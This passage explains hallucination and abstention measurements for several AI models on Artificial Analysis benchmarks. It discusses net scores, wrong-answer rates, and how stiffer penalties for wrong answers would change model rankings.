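In Artificial Analysis's ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but mainly because it answered more questions correctly. When it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about three times in four. GPT-6 Astra had a slightly higher net score (the percentage of answers right minus the percentage wrong), at 44 against 43. It answered at most 65 per cent of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on no more than about 21 per cent.

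By contrast, Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4 per cent each in version 1.1 of the test, so each model is wrong on at most 4 per cent of all the questions, whatever its accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy in this version, 79 per cent, so its wrong answers and abstentions together make up at most 21 per cent.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model knows what it does not know. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in the earlier ranking, 1 per cent, but it is a tiny model that can have known few of the answers. It must have declined nearly every question, much like Rivest and Sloan's program that always outputs "I don't know".

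Reasoning doesn't have to harm abstention. Grok 4.20 in its reasoning mode once had the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, and Gemini 4 Argon achieved its 4 per cent rate at a high reasoning setting. The 24 per cent loss in AbstentionBench reflects how developers trained models at the time. Some of the grading has also changed. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests* reports that Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that reward guessing, from its main index and added AA-Omniscience.

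A net score that weights right and wrong answers equally is still lenient towards errors. If the test deducted 9 points for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.1's score would fall from 43 to about −149, far below the zero it would get by declining every question. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent would stay above zero if it answered more than about 27 per cent of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 might decline more often if the instructions stated the larger penalty, and a test with several stated confidence targets, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would measure whether it does.
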